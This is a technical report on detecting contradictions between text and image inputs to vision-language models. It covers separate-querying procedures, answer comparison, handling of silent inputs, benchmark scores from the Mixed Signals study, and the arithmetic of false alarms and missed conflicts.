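For fixed labels such as "True" and "False", an exact match is enough once the program has standardized capitals and punctuation and converted equivalents such as "yes" and "True" to one form. Replies that don't follow the required format need separate handling. When Popordanoska and colleagues applied strict matching to the multiple-choice questions in *CLASH*, 59.6% of the replies from Phi-3-Vision and 52.3% of those from MiniGPT4-7B matched none of the options. A program that counted each of these as a different answer would report many false contradictions, so it should instead repeat the call or record that there was no usable answer.

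Numbers need a tolerance, because reading a value from a chart is approximate. A common rule is that x and y agree if

|x − y| ≤ max(a, r × max(|x|, |y|)),

where a is a fixed allowance and r is a relative one. Suppose a is 0.1 and r is 0.02. If the image-only answer is 41.5 and the text-only answer is 42, the difference of 0.5 is within the allowance of 0.84, so the answers agree. If the text-only answer is 47, the difference of 5.5 exceeds the allowance of 0.94. The fixed allowance matters near zero, where the relative one becomes tiny.

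Before comparing the answers, the program has to convert units and, for polynomial roots, match the values regardless of order. The tolerance should reflect how accurately the model reads similar charts, so that it prevents false alarms from small reading errors without hiding real differences.

Free-text answers must be compared by meaning. One option is to test for entailment. Statement A entails statement B if B must be true whenever A is true, and two statements that entail each other have the same meaning. The program should first turn each short answer into a full statement, such as "The animal on the sofa is a dog", because a single word is neither true nor false.

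Requiring the two answers to entail each other is too strict a test for detecting conflicts, because compatible answers can fail it. "The animal is a golden retriever" entails "The animal is a dog", but not the other way round, and both can be true of the same animal. A mismatch label should therefore require the answers to contradict each other, not just differ.

| Text-only answer | Image-only answer | Exact match? | Entailment in both directions? | Contradiction? |
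|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | dog | Yes | Yes | No |
| dog | golden retriever | No | No | No |
| dog | cat | No | No | Yes |
| Phillips screwdriver | flathead screwdriver | No | No | Yes |

The screwdriver example comes from one of Lai and Huang's cases, in which the reference answer was "screwdriver" and two models gave the more specific answers. Each answer fits the reference, but they contradict each other, so checking both against a broad category would miss the conflict. The question also matters, because "dog" does not answer a question about the dog's breed.

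A model can also judge the answers. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026), in *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, used GPT-5.4-mini to decide whether free-form replies matched the image, the caption or neither, and its decisions closely matched people's. Lai and Huang used GPT-4o-mini, with a rule to accept answers that were broader or narrower than the reference. One of the two reviewed 719 of its decisions and accepted 718, but saw the judge's label first, which may have made agreement more likely.

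Lai and Huang also repeated some of the judging without showing the judge the accompanying text. The new decisions matched the original ones 90.2% of the time overall, but only 85.7% when the text was false. Extra information in the prompt can apparently change a judge's decision, which is a reason to give the judge only the question and the two answers. Answers from separate queries may also be harder to judge than those in these experiments, because either answer could be wrong and there is no reference answer.

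In the Megagon procedure, the same model call judges the answers and gives the final answer, so the model's expectations could interfere with both tasks. Given "fork" from the image and "spoon" from the text, it might choose "spoon" as more plausible instead of reporting a mismatch. A separate judge that can only return "same", "compatible" or "contradictory" has less opportunity to do this.

Comparing the answers may be harder in practice than on benchmarks. When building *CLASH*, Popordanoska and colleagues screened out synonyms and vague terms such as "several", though both are common in ordinary captions.

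### When an input is silent

An input is silent if it doesn't contain the information needed to answer the question. The Megagon combining prompt covers agreement and contradiction but has no rule for silent inputs. The table below adds that rule, using the hospital example.

| Result | Text | Image | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Report says no pneumonia | Chest X-ray shows none | "No pneumonia" |
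| Differ | Report says pneumonia | Chest X-ray shows none | "Mismatch" |
| One silent | Report doesn't mention the lungs | Chest X-ray shows no pneumonia | "No pneumonia", with a note that only the image supports this |
| Both silent | Report doesn't mention the lungs | X-ray shows a foot | "Cannot tell" |

"Agree" includes compatible answers such as "dog" and "golden retriever", in which case the system can give the more specific one. "Differ" means the answers contradict each other. If neither input answers the question on its own but each provides some relevant details, as with the block on the slope, the system can try to combine them before it returns "cannot tell".

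When one input has no information on a question, it can't contradict the other, so this must not count as disagreement. Counting it could also make the real contradictions harder to find. Suppose, with invented figures, that in 1,000 patient files, 20 reports contradict the X-ray and 300 don't mention the lungs. Even if the model read every file perfectly, the system would issue 320 warnings, and only 20 of them (about 6%) would be for real contradictions.

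An input that supports the answer "no" is different from one that doesn't answer the question. A chest X-ray showing clear lungs supports the answer "no pneumonia", but an X-ray of a foot doesn't show whether the patient has pneumonia. Similarly, a caption that doesn't mention a dog usually leaves open whether there is one in the photograph, but if a complete list of the animals in the photograph doesn't include a dog, then there isn't one.

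These rules depend on the model saying when an input doesn't contain the answer, which many models rarely do. Lan and colleagues added "unknown" to the answer choices and removed the image. Six of the seven models chose "unknown" about 0% of the time, and InternVL3-8B chose it 11% of the time. But when the image was mostly noise, two of those six chose it about 80% of the time, so some models may recognise a noisy image more easily than a missing one.

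Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, found large differences between models given blank images. The Qwen3-VL models refused to answer in 93% to 98% of cases, whereas Pixtral-12B answered in 72%. But when Lan and colleagues provided no image, the Qwen3-VL models they tested almost never chose "unknown". A model's behaviour with one kind of missing evidence is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour with another.

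A model's explanation of its answer may not reveal that the answer is a guess. *MIRAGE* (2026) found no noticeable difference between models' descriptions of images they had received and of images they hadn't. When a model is asked about each input separately, it may guess if one input doesn't contain the answer. That guess can contradict the answer from the other input and cause a false alarm. It can also match the other answer, which makes both inputs appear to support a conclusion that only one supports.

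Training can reduce this problem, but it can also make models too cautious. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), training stopped models from inventing answers about blank images. The models still answered some questions from the wrong image when it was of the right general kind, and they declined to answer from some valid images. Lai and Huang's pipeline using Qwen3-Instruct made a similar error without this training in one case, returning "no tool visible" for a picture of a screwdriver. If a call wrongly finds no answer in one of two conflicting inputs, the system returns the other input's answer without labeling the mismatch. Developers therefore need to test each call both on inputs that clearly answer the question and on blank or irrelevant ones.

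## Test results for the mismatch label

Pezeshkpour and colleagues compared the three-call procedure with the two strategies that keep the text and image in one prompt. With GPT-4o, the three-call procedure was the most accurate on graph connectivity and science questions but the least accurate on polynomial roots and photograph descriptions.

### The test sets and the models

| Task | Source of the examples | Change to the text | Matched pairs | Conflicting pairs |
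|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph connectivity | IsoBench | A few matrix entries | 128 | 128 |
| Convexity | IsoBench | Sign of every coefficient | 256 | 256 |
| Polynomial roots | Generated for the study | One root | 400 | 400 |
| Science questions | IsoBench | Problem text, by hand | 99 | 99 |
| Photograph descriptions | VSR | One spatial relation | 846 | 846 |

IsoBench is a collection of problems that each come in equivalent visual and written forms. VSR (Visual Spatial Reasoning) has more than 10,000 pairs of a photograph and a sentence, each labeled by whether the sentence is true. The researchers took only true sentences from VSR, and GPT-4o mini expanded each one into a paragraph. The prompt required the spatial relation to appear exactly once, so swapping one phrase reversed the meaning.

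The test includes every original pair and its altered version, so half the pairs in each set conflict. A system that always outputs "Mismatch" would be right 50% of the time, and so would one that never does.

The scores below are from the study's preprint, which first appeared in April 2025 and covered five models. The published version appeared in November 2025 in the Findings of EMNLP, a conference on language processing. Megagon Labs lists a sixth model, OpenAI's o4-mini, in its summary of the work but gives no mismatch scores for it. The summary's two GPT-4o scores are the same as the preprint's. The two abstracts describe the three strategies in the same words but differ on modality bias, where the text end of the range changed from −74.4 to −85.1, perhaps because of o4-mini.

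### Scores for the three strategies

Each cell gives accuracy in percent, followed by the F1 score in brackets. F1 combines the share of conflicts a system catches with the share of its warnings that are right.

| Model and strategy | Connectivity | Convexity | Roots | Science | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | | | | | |
| Verbalized | 67.6 (55.6) | 87.3 (86.8) | 72.0 (62.7) | 78.3 (75.7) | 76.3 (77.2) |
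| Chain-of-thought | 58.6 (30.3) | 82.8 (80.4) | 69.3 (56.7) | 75.3 (68.4) | 73.9 (72.2) |
| Separate querying | 81.3 (80.8) | 85.0 (85.9) | 68.3 (75.9) | 79.3 (79.4) | 68.7 (68.7) |
| **GPT-4o mini** | | | | | |
| Verbalized | 51.5 (17.3) | 70.9 (63.7) | 71.4 (65.8) | 63.1 (45.1) | 74.6 (79.2) |
| Chain-of-thought | 56.3 (39.8) | 82.8 (82.2) | 72.1 (63.1) | 61.6 (40.6) | 54.6 (55.6) |
| Separate querying | 73.8 (73.1) | 83.6 (84.4) | 70.4 (77.1) | 69.2 (70.5) | 41.6 (45.7) |
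| **Llama-3.2 90B** | | | | | |
| Verbalized | 50.7 (41.6) | 56.4 (60.1) | 55.3 (62.8) | 68.1 (58.2) | 45.8 (35.1) |
| Chain-of-thought | 51.1 (12.5) | 54.1 (32.2) | 52.6 (44.6) | 57.0 (30.8) | 46.6 (19.3) |
| Separate querying | 52.7 (52.5) | 60.7 (62.9) | 53.5 (63.6) | 68.1 (71.2) | 10.2 (9.9) |
| **Qwen2-VL 72B** | | | | | |
| Verbalized | 52.7 (48.9) | 50.1 (3.7) | 52.1 (44.2) | 61.6 (40.6) | 76.0 (79.0) |
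| Chain-of-thought | 48.8 (25.9) | 50.9 (27.2) | 52.7 (33.6) | 54.5 (19.6) | 80.5 (79.0) |
| Separate querying | 49.6 (25.4) | 54.8 (62.0) | 50.6 (64.9) | 62.6 (63.7) | 23.2 (24.7) |
| **Qwen2-VL 7B** | | | | | |
| Verbalized | 49.6 (7.1) | 53.5 (36.7) | 50.3 (14.6) | 58.5 (51.7) | 57.0 (68.0) |
| Chain-of-thought | 50.0 (0.0) | 49.8 (16.2) | 49.8 (8.2) | 50.5 (15.5) | 64.6 (70.5) |

Qwen2-VL 7B has no row for separate querying because it couldn't do the tasks without an image. For the other four models, there are 20 comparisons, one for each model and task. Separate querying was more accurate than the verbalized prompt in nine, less accurate in ten and equally accurate in one.

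The clearest gains are on connectivity, where separate querying raised accuracy by 13.7 percentage points for GPT-4o and 22.3 for GPT-4o mini. Several other differences are too small to mean much. GPT-4o's lead on science questions is two pairs out of 198, and its deficit on convexity is about twelve out of 512. The preprint gives a single score for each combination, with no margin of error.

The chain-of-thought prompt is the better comparison for testing whether keeping the inputs apart helps, because it lists nearly the same steps but leaves both inputs in view. Separate querying was more accurate in 13 of the 20 cases, including every model on connectivity, convexity and science. For GPT-4o on connectivity, separate querying scored 81.3% and the chain-of-thought prompt scored 58.6%. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because separate querying also makes the final decision in a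 new call with a much shorter prompt. Still, the results suggest that instructing a model to consider each input alone is a poor substitute for withholding the other input.

On photograph descriptions, separate querying was the least accurate strategy for all four models, and three of them fell below 50%.

### Why accuracy and F1 can disagree

Both measures treat the mismatch label as a yes-or-no decision. If a system answers a matched pair wrongly, the result apparently still counts as correct, because the system did not label the pair a mismatch. Qwen2-VL 7B scored 50.0% on connectivity with an F1 of zero, which means it never labelled a conflicting pair a mismatch. It could answer only 53.1% of the matched pairs correctly from both inputs, so its score would have been far lower if wrong answers counted against it.

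Let D be the number of conflicts detected, M the number missed, F the number of false alarms and N the number of pairs. Then

accuracy = 1 − (F + M) / N

F1 = 2D / (2D + F + M).

Accuracy depends only on the total number of errors. F1 also rises with the number of conflicts detected, but not with the number of matched pairs correctly left unlabelled. Two strategies with similar error totals can therefore have very different F1 scores.

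This happened with GPT-4o on polynomial roots. The preprint doesn't give the underlying counts, but one can calculate them approximately from the two scores and the size of the set:

| Strategy | Conflicts detected | Conflicts missed | False alarms | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized | 188 | 212 | 12 | 72.0% | 62.7% |
| Separate querying | 399 | 1 | 253 | 68.3% | 75.9% |

The verbalized prompt was more accurate, with 224 errors against 254 for separate querying. But separate querying detected more than twice as many conflicts, which gave it the higher F1. A user who looked only at F1 would choose separate querying, even though it gave a false warning on 63% of the matched pairs.

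F1 can also be high when a model labels nearly every pair a mismatch. On a balanced set, a system that ignored its inputs and labelled every pair a mismatch would have an F1 of 66.7%. Qwen2-VL 72B did slightly worse with separate querying on roots, at 64.9%. Its F1 and accuracy together imply that it labelled about 91% of the conflicting pairs a mismatch, but also about 90% of the matched ones. Accuracy shows the problem much more clearly, because the model's 50.6% is close to the 50% expected from guessing.

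For any balanced set, the two published scores are enough to recover the share of conflicts detected, d, and the share of matched pairs that raise a false alarm, a:

d = F1 × (1 − accuracy) / (1 − F1)

a = d + 1 − 2 × accuracy.

The table below shows the results of these formulas for GPT-4o. Each cell gives d first and then a, both in percent. Because the published scores are rounded, some of these values could be off by about one percentage point.

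| Task | Verbalized | Chain-of-thought | Separate querying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | 41 / 5 | 18 / 1 | 79 / 16 |
| Convexity | 84 / 9 | 71 / 5 | 91 / 21 |
| Roots | 47 / 3 | 40 / 2 | 100 / 63 |
| Science | 68 / 11 | 54 / 3 | 80 / 21 |
| Photographs | 80 / 28 | 68 / 20 | 69 / 31 |

Separate querying raised more false alarms than either joint prompt on every task, and detected more conflicts on every task except photographs. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful false alarms are compared with missed conflicts. On connectivity, separate querying raised roughly 11 more false alarms per 100 matched files and detected roughly 38 more conflicts per 100 conflicting files, which a hospital might accept. On convexity, the increases were 12 false alarms and about 8 detections.

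The verbalized prompt's results also show that a model with a strong modality bias can still report a conflict. GPT-4o's bias was stronger on convexity than on connectivity, but when the prompt offered "Mismatch" as an answer, the model detected 84% of the convexity conflicts and only 41% of the connectivity conflicts. Developers would have to test the simple instruction on their own task before deciding that they need separate calls.

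### When separate querying works

Pezeshkpour and colleagues conclude that separate querying appears effective only when the model's image-only and text-only answers are both reasonably accurate, though they don't say how accurate they must be. GPT-4o mini's results on connectivity fit this conclusion well. The model was right more than 80% of the time with either input alone, and it gained a great deal from separate querying.

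Llama had the most extreme failure, scoring 10.2% on photographs. Random labelling would score about 50%, so Llama's labels were systematically reversed. It labelled about 90% of the matched pairs as mismatches, but only 10% of the conflicting ones. Every statement in this set was true of its photograph, but only 12.6% of Llama's image-only answers were right, so it probably answered "false" to most of the statements. A "false" answer contradicts an accurate description and agrees with an altered one.

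The set contains only true statements, so 10.2% is not a good estimate of Llama's performance on photographs in general. If half the statements had been false, a habit of answering "false" would have produced the right image-only answer for that half. The result still shows how badly the method can fail when one of the separate answers is unreliable.

Separate querying is not always the best choice, even when the model is accurate with each input. On convexity, GPT-4o was right more than 90% of the time from either the plot or the formula, but the verbalized prompt still did about as well as separate querying, with one call instead of three. The researchers found that if a model is accurate on the original task, at least one of the three strategies detects mismatches effectively, but which one varies with the model and the task.

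### Limits of the experiment

Two of the five sets are small. The connectivity set, which provides the strongest evidence for separate querying, has 128 graphs, and the science set has 99 problems. Each graph appears in one matched pair and one conflicting pair, so the 256 connectivity pairs are less informative than 256 unrelated pairs would be.

The conflicts are also more clear-cut than those a deployed system would face. Every alteration was meant to change the answer to the one question the model received, and in most of the tasks each input contains enough information to answer it. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about inputs that don't contain the answer, or about texts that contradict the image on a point the question doesn't cover.

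Conflicts make up half the pairs in the test set but are probably much rarer in practice, which would make a mismatch label less reliable. On connectivity, about 83% of GPT-4o's mismatch labels under separate querying were correct. If only one pair in ten conflicted and the model's error rates stayed the same, about 35% would be correct. Both percentages are calculated from the published scores.

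Pezeshkpour and colleagues acknowledge that five models and five benchmarks may not represent the full range of models or real conflicts, and that the strategies may not work everywhere. They describe only one prompt for each strategy, so a different wording might change the ranking, and they print the strategy prompts only for connectivity. They also use a model to compare the two answers in every case. Because they didn't test a fixed rule in code for that comparison, it is hard to tell how many errors arose there and how many in the separate calls.

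The four models with scores for separate querying are also old, all dating from 2024. Newer models may read each input more accurately, which would help separate querying, but they may also be better at reporting a conflict from a joint prompt, as GPT-5 was on *CLASH*. The connectivity advantage could therefore have grown, shrunk or disappeared.

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the experiment or tested the same three calls on models released in 2026. *CLASH* is a later and larger test of whether models notice contradictions, but it puts the photograph and caption in one prompt. Lai and Huang's two-call test used newer models but had no mismatch label.

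Anyone who repeats the experiment will need matched pairs as well as conflicting ones, because a model can learn or be prompted to warn too often. When Popordanoska and colleagues fine-tuned models on *CLASH*, they guarded against this by choosing the original caption or the conflicting one with equal probability for each example. The Megagon researchers have released their data and code, so repeating the experiment on current models would mostly mean running the same prompts again.

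## How errors in the separate answers become false alarms and missed conflicts

Separate querying works only if both single-input answers are very accurate. On a yes-or-no question, two calls that are each right 90% of the time lead to the right label only 82% of the time.

### The arithmetic for a yes-or-no question

Let p be the probability that the text-only answer is correct and v the probability that the image-only answer is correct. An answer is correct if it matches what its own input supports, even if that input is false. Assume that the comparison is error-free and that the two calls' errors are independent.

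In a matched pair, the two answers agree if both calls are right, which has probability pv. They also agree if both calls are wrong, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. The system therefore passes the pair with probability

R = pv + (1 − p)(1 − v)

and raises a false alarm with probability 1 − R.

In a conflicting pair, the answers differ if both calls are right. They also differ if both are wrong, because each call then gives the answer that the other input supports. The system misses the conflict only when exactly one call is wrong. The probability of detecting a conflict is therefore also R, where p is now the accuracy on the altered text.

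| Text-only accuracy | Image-only accuracy | R |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 98% |
| 95% | 95% | 90.5% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% |
| 80% | 80% | 68% |
| 70% | 70% | 58% |
| 90% | 50% | 50% |
| 97% | 30% | 31% |

The last two rows are easier to understand if the formula is rearranged:

R = ½ + 2(p − ½)(v − ½).

If either call is right exactly half the time, R is 50% regardless of the other call's accuracy. If one call is right less than half the time and the other more than half, R falls below 50%, which is worse than random labeling. If both are right more than half the time, R can't exceed the accuracy of the weaker call.

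The label can also be correct when both answers are wrong. If each call is 90% accurate, 1 in 82 of the matched pairs that pass do so because both calls gave the same wrong answer.

### Predictions and published scores

In the preprint of *Mixed Signals*, Pezeshkpour and colleagues report each model's accuracy with one input at a time, so the formula can be tested on the three tasks with two possible answers. Half the pairs in each set conflict, so the predicted accuracy is the average of R for the original text and R for the altered text. For GPT-4o mini on graph connectivity, these are 75.2% and 70.9%, which gives a prediction of 73.0%, compared with an observed score of 73.8%.

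The predictions in the table are new calculations, and the other figures come from the preprint. All are percentages.

| Task and model | Original text alone | Altered text alone | Image alone | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Connectivity** | | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 92.9 | 84.3 | 96.0 | 85.5 | 81.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 86.7 | 80.4 | 84.3 | 73.0 | 73.8 |
| Llama-3.2 90B | 57.8 | 58.5 | 55.4 | 50.9 | 52.7 |
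| Qwen2-VL 72B | 50.7 | 54.6 | 50.7 | 50.0 | 49.6 |
| **Convexity** | | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 94.1 | 90.2 | 92.5 | 85.8 | 85.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.3 | 95.3 | 91.4 | 87.5 | 83.6 |
| Llama-3.2 90B | 85.9 | 86.3 | 54.2 | 53.0 | 60.7 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 61.7 | 60.5 | 73.4 | 55.2 | 54.8 |
| **Photographs** | | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 98.8 | 95.9 | 67.7 | 66.8 | 68.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 96.6 | 99.1 | 35.9 | 36.5 | 41.6 |
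| Llama-3.2 90B | 93.1 | 98.3 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 97.5 | 97.9 | 30.6 | 31.5 | 23.2 |

The predictions are off by 3.4 percentage points on average, and eight of the twelve are within five points. The formula correctly predicts that three of the scores on photographs fall far below 50%. Every model read the descriptions almost perfectly there, so R is close to the image-only accuracy, which was below 50% for every model except GPT-4o.

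Some of the close matches between predicted and published accuracy are weak evidence for the formula. On connectivity, the formula predicts that Qwen2-VL 72B would label about half of all pairs a mismatch, but the model's published accuracy and F1 imply that it labelled only about 17% of the conflicting pairs and 18% of the matched ones. Its accuracy is still close to the prediction because any model that labels both kinds of pair a mismatch equally often scores about 50%. GPT-4o mini's result on the same task is better evidence. The formula predicts that it would detect 71% of the conflicts and raise false alarms on 25% of the matched pairs, and its published scores imply 71% and 24%.

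The formula's second-largest prediction error is for Llama's convexity score. The formula gives a detection rate of 53% and a false-alarm rate of 47%, while the published scores imply about 67% and 45%. With 256 conflicting pairs, the 14-point difference in detection is unlikely to be due to chance.

Correlated errors can't account for all the misses either. On convexity, GPT-4o mini was wrong on 4.7% of the texts and 8.6% of the images. Even if no pair contained both errors, they could mislabel at most 13.3% of the pairs, but the system got 16.4% wrong. GPT-4o on connectivity and Qwen2-VL 72B on photographs also made more errors than the two calls could have caused, while GPT-4o mini on photographs made fewer than the minimum the two calls' error rates imply.

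Something else must have affected these four scores. The combining call may have compared the two answers incorrectly, or corrected some of them. The prompts for measuring single-input accuracy also differ slightly because they lack the instruction to extract relevant details.

### Questions with many possible answers

When a question has more than two possible answers, two wrong answers may differ. This makes conflicts easier to detect but does little to prevent false alarms.

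Suppose there are k possible answers and each call, when wrong, picks one of the other k − 1 at random. A matched pair passes with probability

pv + (1 − p)(1 − v) / (k − 1).

A conflict goes undetected if one call is right and the other happens to give the same answer, or if both are wrong and pick the same third answer. The probability of this is

[p(1 − v) + v(1 − p)] / (k − 1) + (1 − p)(1 − v)(k − 2) / (k − 1)².

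With k = 2, both expressions reduce to the yes-or-no case. The table gives the results for two calls of equal accuracy.

| Accuracy of each call | Possible answers | False alarms | Conflicts detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 18% | 82% |
| 90% | 4 | 19% | 94% |
| 90% | Very many | 19% | Nearly 100% |
| 70% | 2 | 42% | 58% |
| 70% | 4 | 48% | 84% |
| 70% | Very many | 51% | Nearly 100% |

A high detection rate on an open-ended question is therefore weak evidence that a system works, because two calls that returned random numbers would almost always disagree and so flag almost every conflict.

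Polynomial roots are close to the last case, since a wrong list of roots could be almost anything. GPT-4o found the roots correctly from 98.8% of the plots but only 34.7% of the original formulas. Both answers should therefore be right on about 34% of the matched pairs, and the other 66% should be false alarms. The false-alarm rate calculated from the published scores is 63%, with almost every conflict detected. For GPT-4o mini, the predicted rate is 63% and the rate calculated from the scores is 59%.

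The two open models fit the prediction less well. Llama was right on 31.6% of the original formulas and 16.7% of the plots, so about 95% of the matched pairs should have raised a false alarm and nearly all the conflicts should have been detected. The implied rates are 74% for false alarms and 81% for detected conflicts. Llama's overall accuracy, 53.5%, is within a point of the predicted 52.6% because having fewer false alarms than predicted made up for missing more conflicts. The preprint describes its roots figures as "average accuracy" without defining the term. If a partly correct list earned partial credit, the share of fully correct lists would be lower than these figures, and the predicted false-alarm rates would be higher.

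The assumption that wrong answers are random appears to fail on the science questions. If each question has four options, random errors would lead GPT-4o to raise false alarms on 21% of the matched pairs and detect 92% of the conflicts. The implied false-alarm rate matches at 21%, but the detection rate is 80%. When one call was wrong, it may often have picked the option that the other input supported, perhaps because the researchers chose plausible options when they altered the texts. The combining call could also have resolved some disagreements without reporting them.

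### When conflicts are rare

The share of warnings that are right also depends on how common conflicts are. If π is the share of pairs that conflict, d the detection rate and a the false-alarm rate, then

share of warnings that are right = πd / [πd + (1 − π)a].

The formula for R predicts that GPT-4o would detect 81.6% of the conflicts on connectivity and raise false alarms on 10.5% of the matched pairs. Suppose a hospital system had the same rates and 10,000 files, of which 2% (an invented figure) contained a conflict. The system would catch 163 of the 200 conflicts and miss 37. It would also raise 1,029 false alarms among the 9,800 matched files, so only about 14% of its warnings would be right.

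| Share of pairs that conflict | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 89% |
| 10% | 46% |
| 2% | 14% |
| 0.5% | 4% |

With the rates implied by GPT-4o's published scores, 79% and 16%, the figure for 2% conflicts drops to 9%.

Such a system can still help decide which files a person should check first. Conflicts are about seven times as common among files with a warning as among all files, and only about 0.4% of files without a warning contain one. But staff would have to check roughly seven flagged files to find each real conflict, and they might start to ignore the warnings.

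Suppose the questions are yes-or-no and the model reads the original and altered texts equally well. Half the warnings are then correct when R, the chance that the comparison classifies a pair correctly, equals 1 − π, where π is the share of pairs that conflict. If 2% of pairs conflict, R must be 98%, which requires the model to be about 99% accurate on both the text and the image.

Newer models don't necessarily meet this standard, even when the image is easy to read. In *Same Content, Different Answers*, van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models the same questions as text, as a picture of that text and as a mixture of the two. They counted only questions whose words the model had transcribed correctly. GPT-5-mini was the most consistent, giving the same answer in all three formats 90.7% of the time. The figure was 71.3% for GPT-4o mini and 14.9% for Phi-4, a small open model.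 If all of GPT-5-mini's inconsistencies were between the text and the picture, simply comparing those two answers would raise false alarms on 9.3% of matched pairs. If 2% of all pairs were real conflicts, at most 18% of the warnings would then be right.

Asking the model to transcribe the picture before answering doesn't reliably help. GPT-5-mini improved on many of the tests, but DeepSeek-VL2-Small lost 13.1 percentage points on one set of general-knowledge questions.

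False alarms in real material can also have causes that benchmarks leave out. *MERIT* (2025) describes a system that checks news posts for misinformation, including images that don't belong with their text. It wrongly flagged 34.3% of the genuine news items, and 61.2% of these errors came from a weak link between image and text. For example, the photograph in a genuine article about a beached whale showed a whale, but not enough to confirm the location in the headline. The system uses web searches and several specialised modules instead of separate querying, but separate querying would make the same mistake if the comparison counted information missing from the image as a disagreement.

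### When the two calls' errors are related

Some errors affect only one call and are close to independent of errors in the other. *SEAM* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that counted 7 carbon atoms in a written chemical formula instead of 11, because it processed the formula in misleading pieces. It counted correctly from a diagram of the same molecule. Another model reported four paths between two points in a drawing of a network after inventing some links, but correctly found two paths from the text.

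Other errors have a common cause, and their effect depends on what that cause is. Suppose both calls are always right on 80% of the pairs, which are easy, and right half the time on the other 20%. Each call is then 90% accurate overall, as in the earlier example, but the rates can differ from 82%:

| How errors occur | Matched pairs passed | Conflicts detected |
|---|---|---|
| Independently across all pairs | 82% | 82% |
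| Each call guesses separately on the hard pairs | 90% | 90% |
| Both calls give the same default answer on the hard pairs | 100% | 80% |

In the second row, the text and image errors occur on the same pairs, so they cause fewer wrong labels. When both answers are wrong, they still agree on a matched pair and differ on a conflicting one, so the label is correct.

In the third row, the calls are biased toward the same answer. If both return "no" whenever a file is hard to read, they never disagree about a hard file, so false alarms disappear but every hard conflict goes undetected. The 100% is also misleading, because the correct answer is "yes" on half of the hard matched files, so a tenth of all matched files pass with a wrong answer that both inputs appear to support.

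The two answers are likely to share a preference when both calls use the same model. In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) treat the answer from each input as a combination of the evidence in that input and the model's prior belief. They measure the prior by asking the question with neither input. In log odds, the text-only preference is e_T + π₀ and the image-only preference is e_V + π₀, where e_T and e_V are the evidence in the text and the image, and π₀ is the prior they share.

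In a made-up example, a model's prior favours "no pneumonia" by 4 to 1, and a report is evidence for pneumonia by 3 to 1. The combined odds still favour "no pneumonia" by 4 to 3, so the text-only call answers "no". If the X-ray shows clear lungs, the image-only call also answers "no", and the system misses the conflict between the report and the X-ray. If the X-ray is instead evidence for pneumonia by 3 to 1, both calls still answer "no", so the system finds no conflict but both answers are wrong.

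Barua and colleagues tested this account on prompts that contained both the text and the image. They blurred the images and replaced words in the texts of 2,765 conflicting examples, then fitted a formula with one weight for text evidence and one for image evidence. For combinations of blur and word replacement outside the fitted data, the formula explained 69% to 86% of the variation in the preferences of four open models. A version in which the effect of one input depended on the other did no better. The experiment tested how models combine evidence, so it doesn't measure how often both separate calls make errors on the same pair.

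*SEAM* provides more direct evidence. It has 3,200 four-option questions about chess, chemistry, music and networks, each presented both in a standard written notation and as a diagram. The two versions contain essentially the same information, so any difference between a model's two answers would be a false alarm.

GPT-5 was right on 80.4% of the written versions and 63.2% of the diagrams. If its errors were independent and its wrong answers random, the two answers would agree 53.2% of the time, but they agreed 62.7% of the time. The other 20 models' answers also agreed more often than the same calculation predicts, by about 3 to 16 percentage points. Differences in difficulty between subjects explain little of GPT-5's excess agreement, since calculating the expected agreement separately for each of the four subjects gives an average of 53.3%.

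Tang and colleagues describe the agreement as low and often close to chance, but they calculate chance agreement as if a model were equally accurate with both inputs. Chance agreement is lower when calculated from the model's accuracy on each input. Either way, a system that used GPT-5 and reported every difference between its answers would raise a false alarm on 37.3% of these pairs. *SEAM* has no conflicting pairs, so it can't be used to test whether the agreement above chance would also hide conflicts.

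When a question has several answer options, the two calls may also choose the same wrong one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. All the models read the same text, so the 87% figure is probably higher than it would be if one call read a text and the other an image.

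### Estimating the rates before deployment

Developers can measure the false-alarm and detection rates, without assuming independence, on a labelled sample of their own material that includes both matched and conflicting pairs. Lai and Huang tried a "leaky" witness, which received the external text with an instruction to use it to help identify objects. If a leaky image call copied the text's answer, the two answers would always agree, so the system would raise no false alarms and detect no conflicts. A test with only matched pairs would give that system a perfect score.

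Developers have to create conflicts to measure detection, because a random sample of real files contains too few. If 2% of files contain conflicts, a sample of 1,000 would include about 20. If the system caught 16 of them, its detection rate would be 80%, with a 95% margin of error of roughly 18 percentage points.

*Dual-Side Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) creates mismatches by pairing each visual input with the most similar text from a different source, after excluding duplicates and near-duplicates. These mismatches are harder to detect than random pairings, where the text is often about an obviously different subject. But a similar text may support the same answer to the question, so a person has to check that each pair conflicts. Files with known, real errors are also worth including, because created conflicts may be easier or harder to detect than natural ones.

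People should supply the correct answers for the sample. Kim and colleagues found that a model judging weaker models overestimated their accuracy because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. A model that checks the sample could similarly miss the errors the developers are looking for.

For each pair, the developers should save the text-only answer, the image-only answer and the final output. They can then locate the source of the errors in three steps:

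1. Calculate p and v separately for the matched and conflicting pairs, and use them to predict how often the two answers should agree.
2. Compare this with how often they actually agree. A large difference suggests that the errors are related.
3. Compare the actual disagreements with the mismatch labels. Any difference comes from the comparison.

The pooled rates can hide a serious weakness, so it helps to measure them separately for "yes" and "no" answers and for different kinds of image. Van Sprang and colleagues found that changes in resolution and text colour affected accuracy even when a model had transcribed the words correctly. The sample images should therefore match the quality of those the deployed system will receive.

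The sample size determines how far to trust the result. For a rate r measured on n independent pairs, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(r(1 − r) / n).

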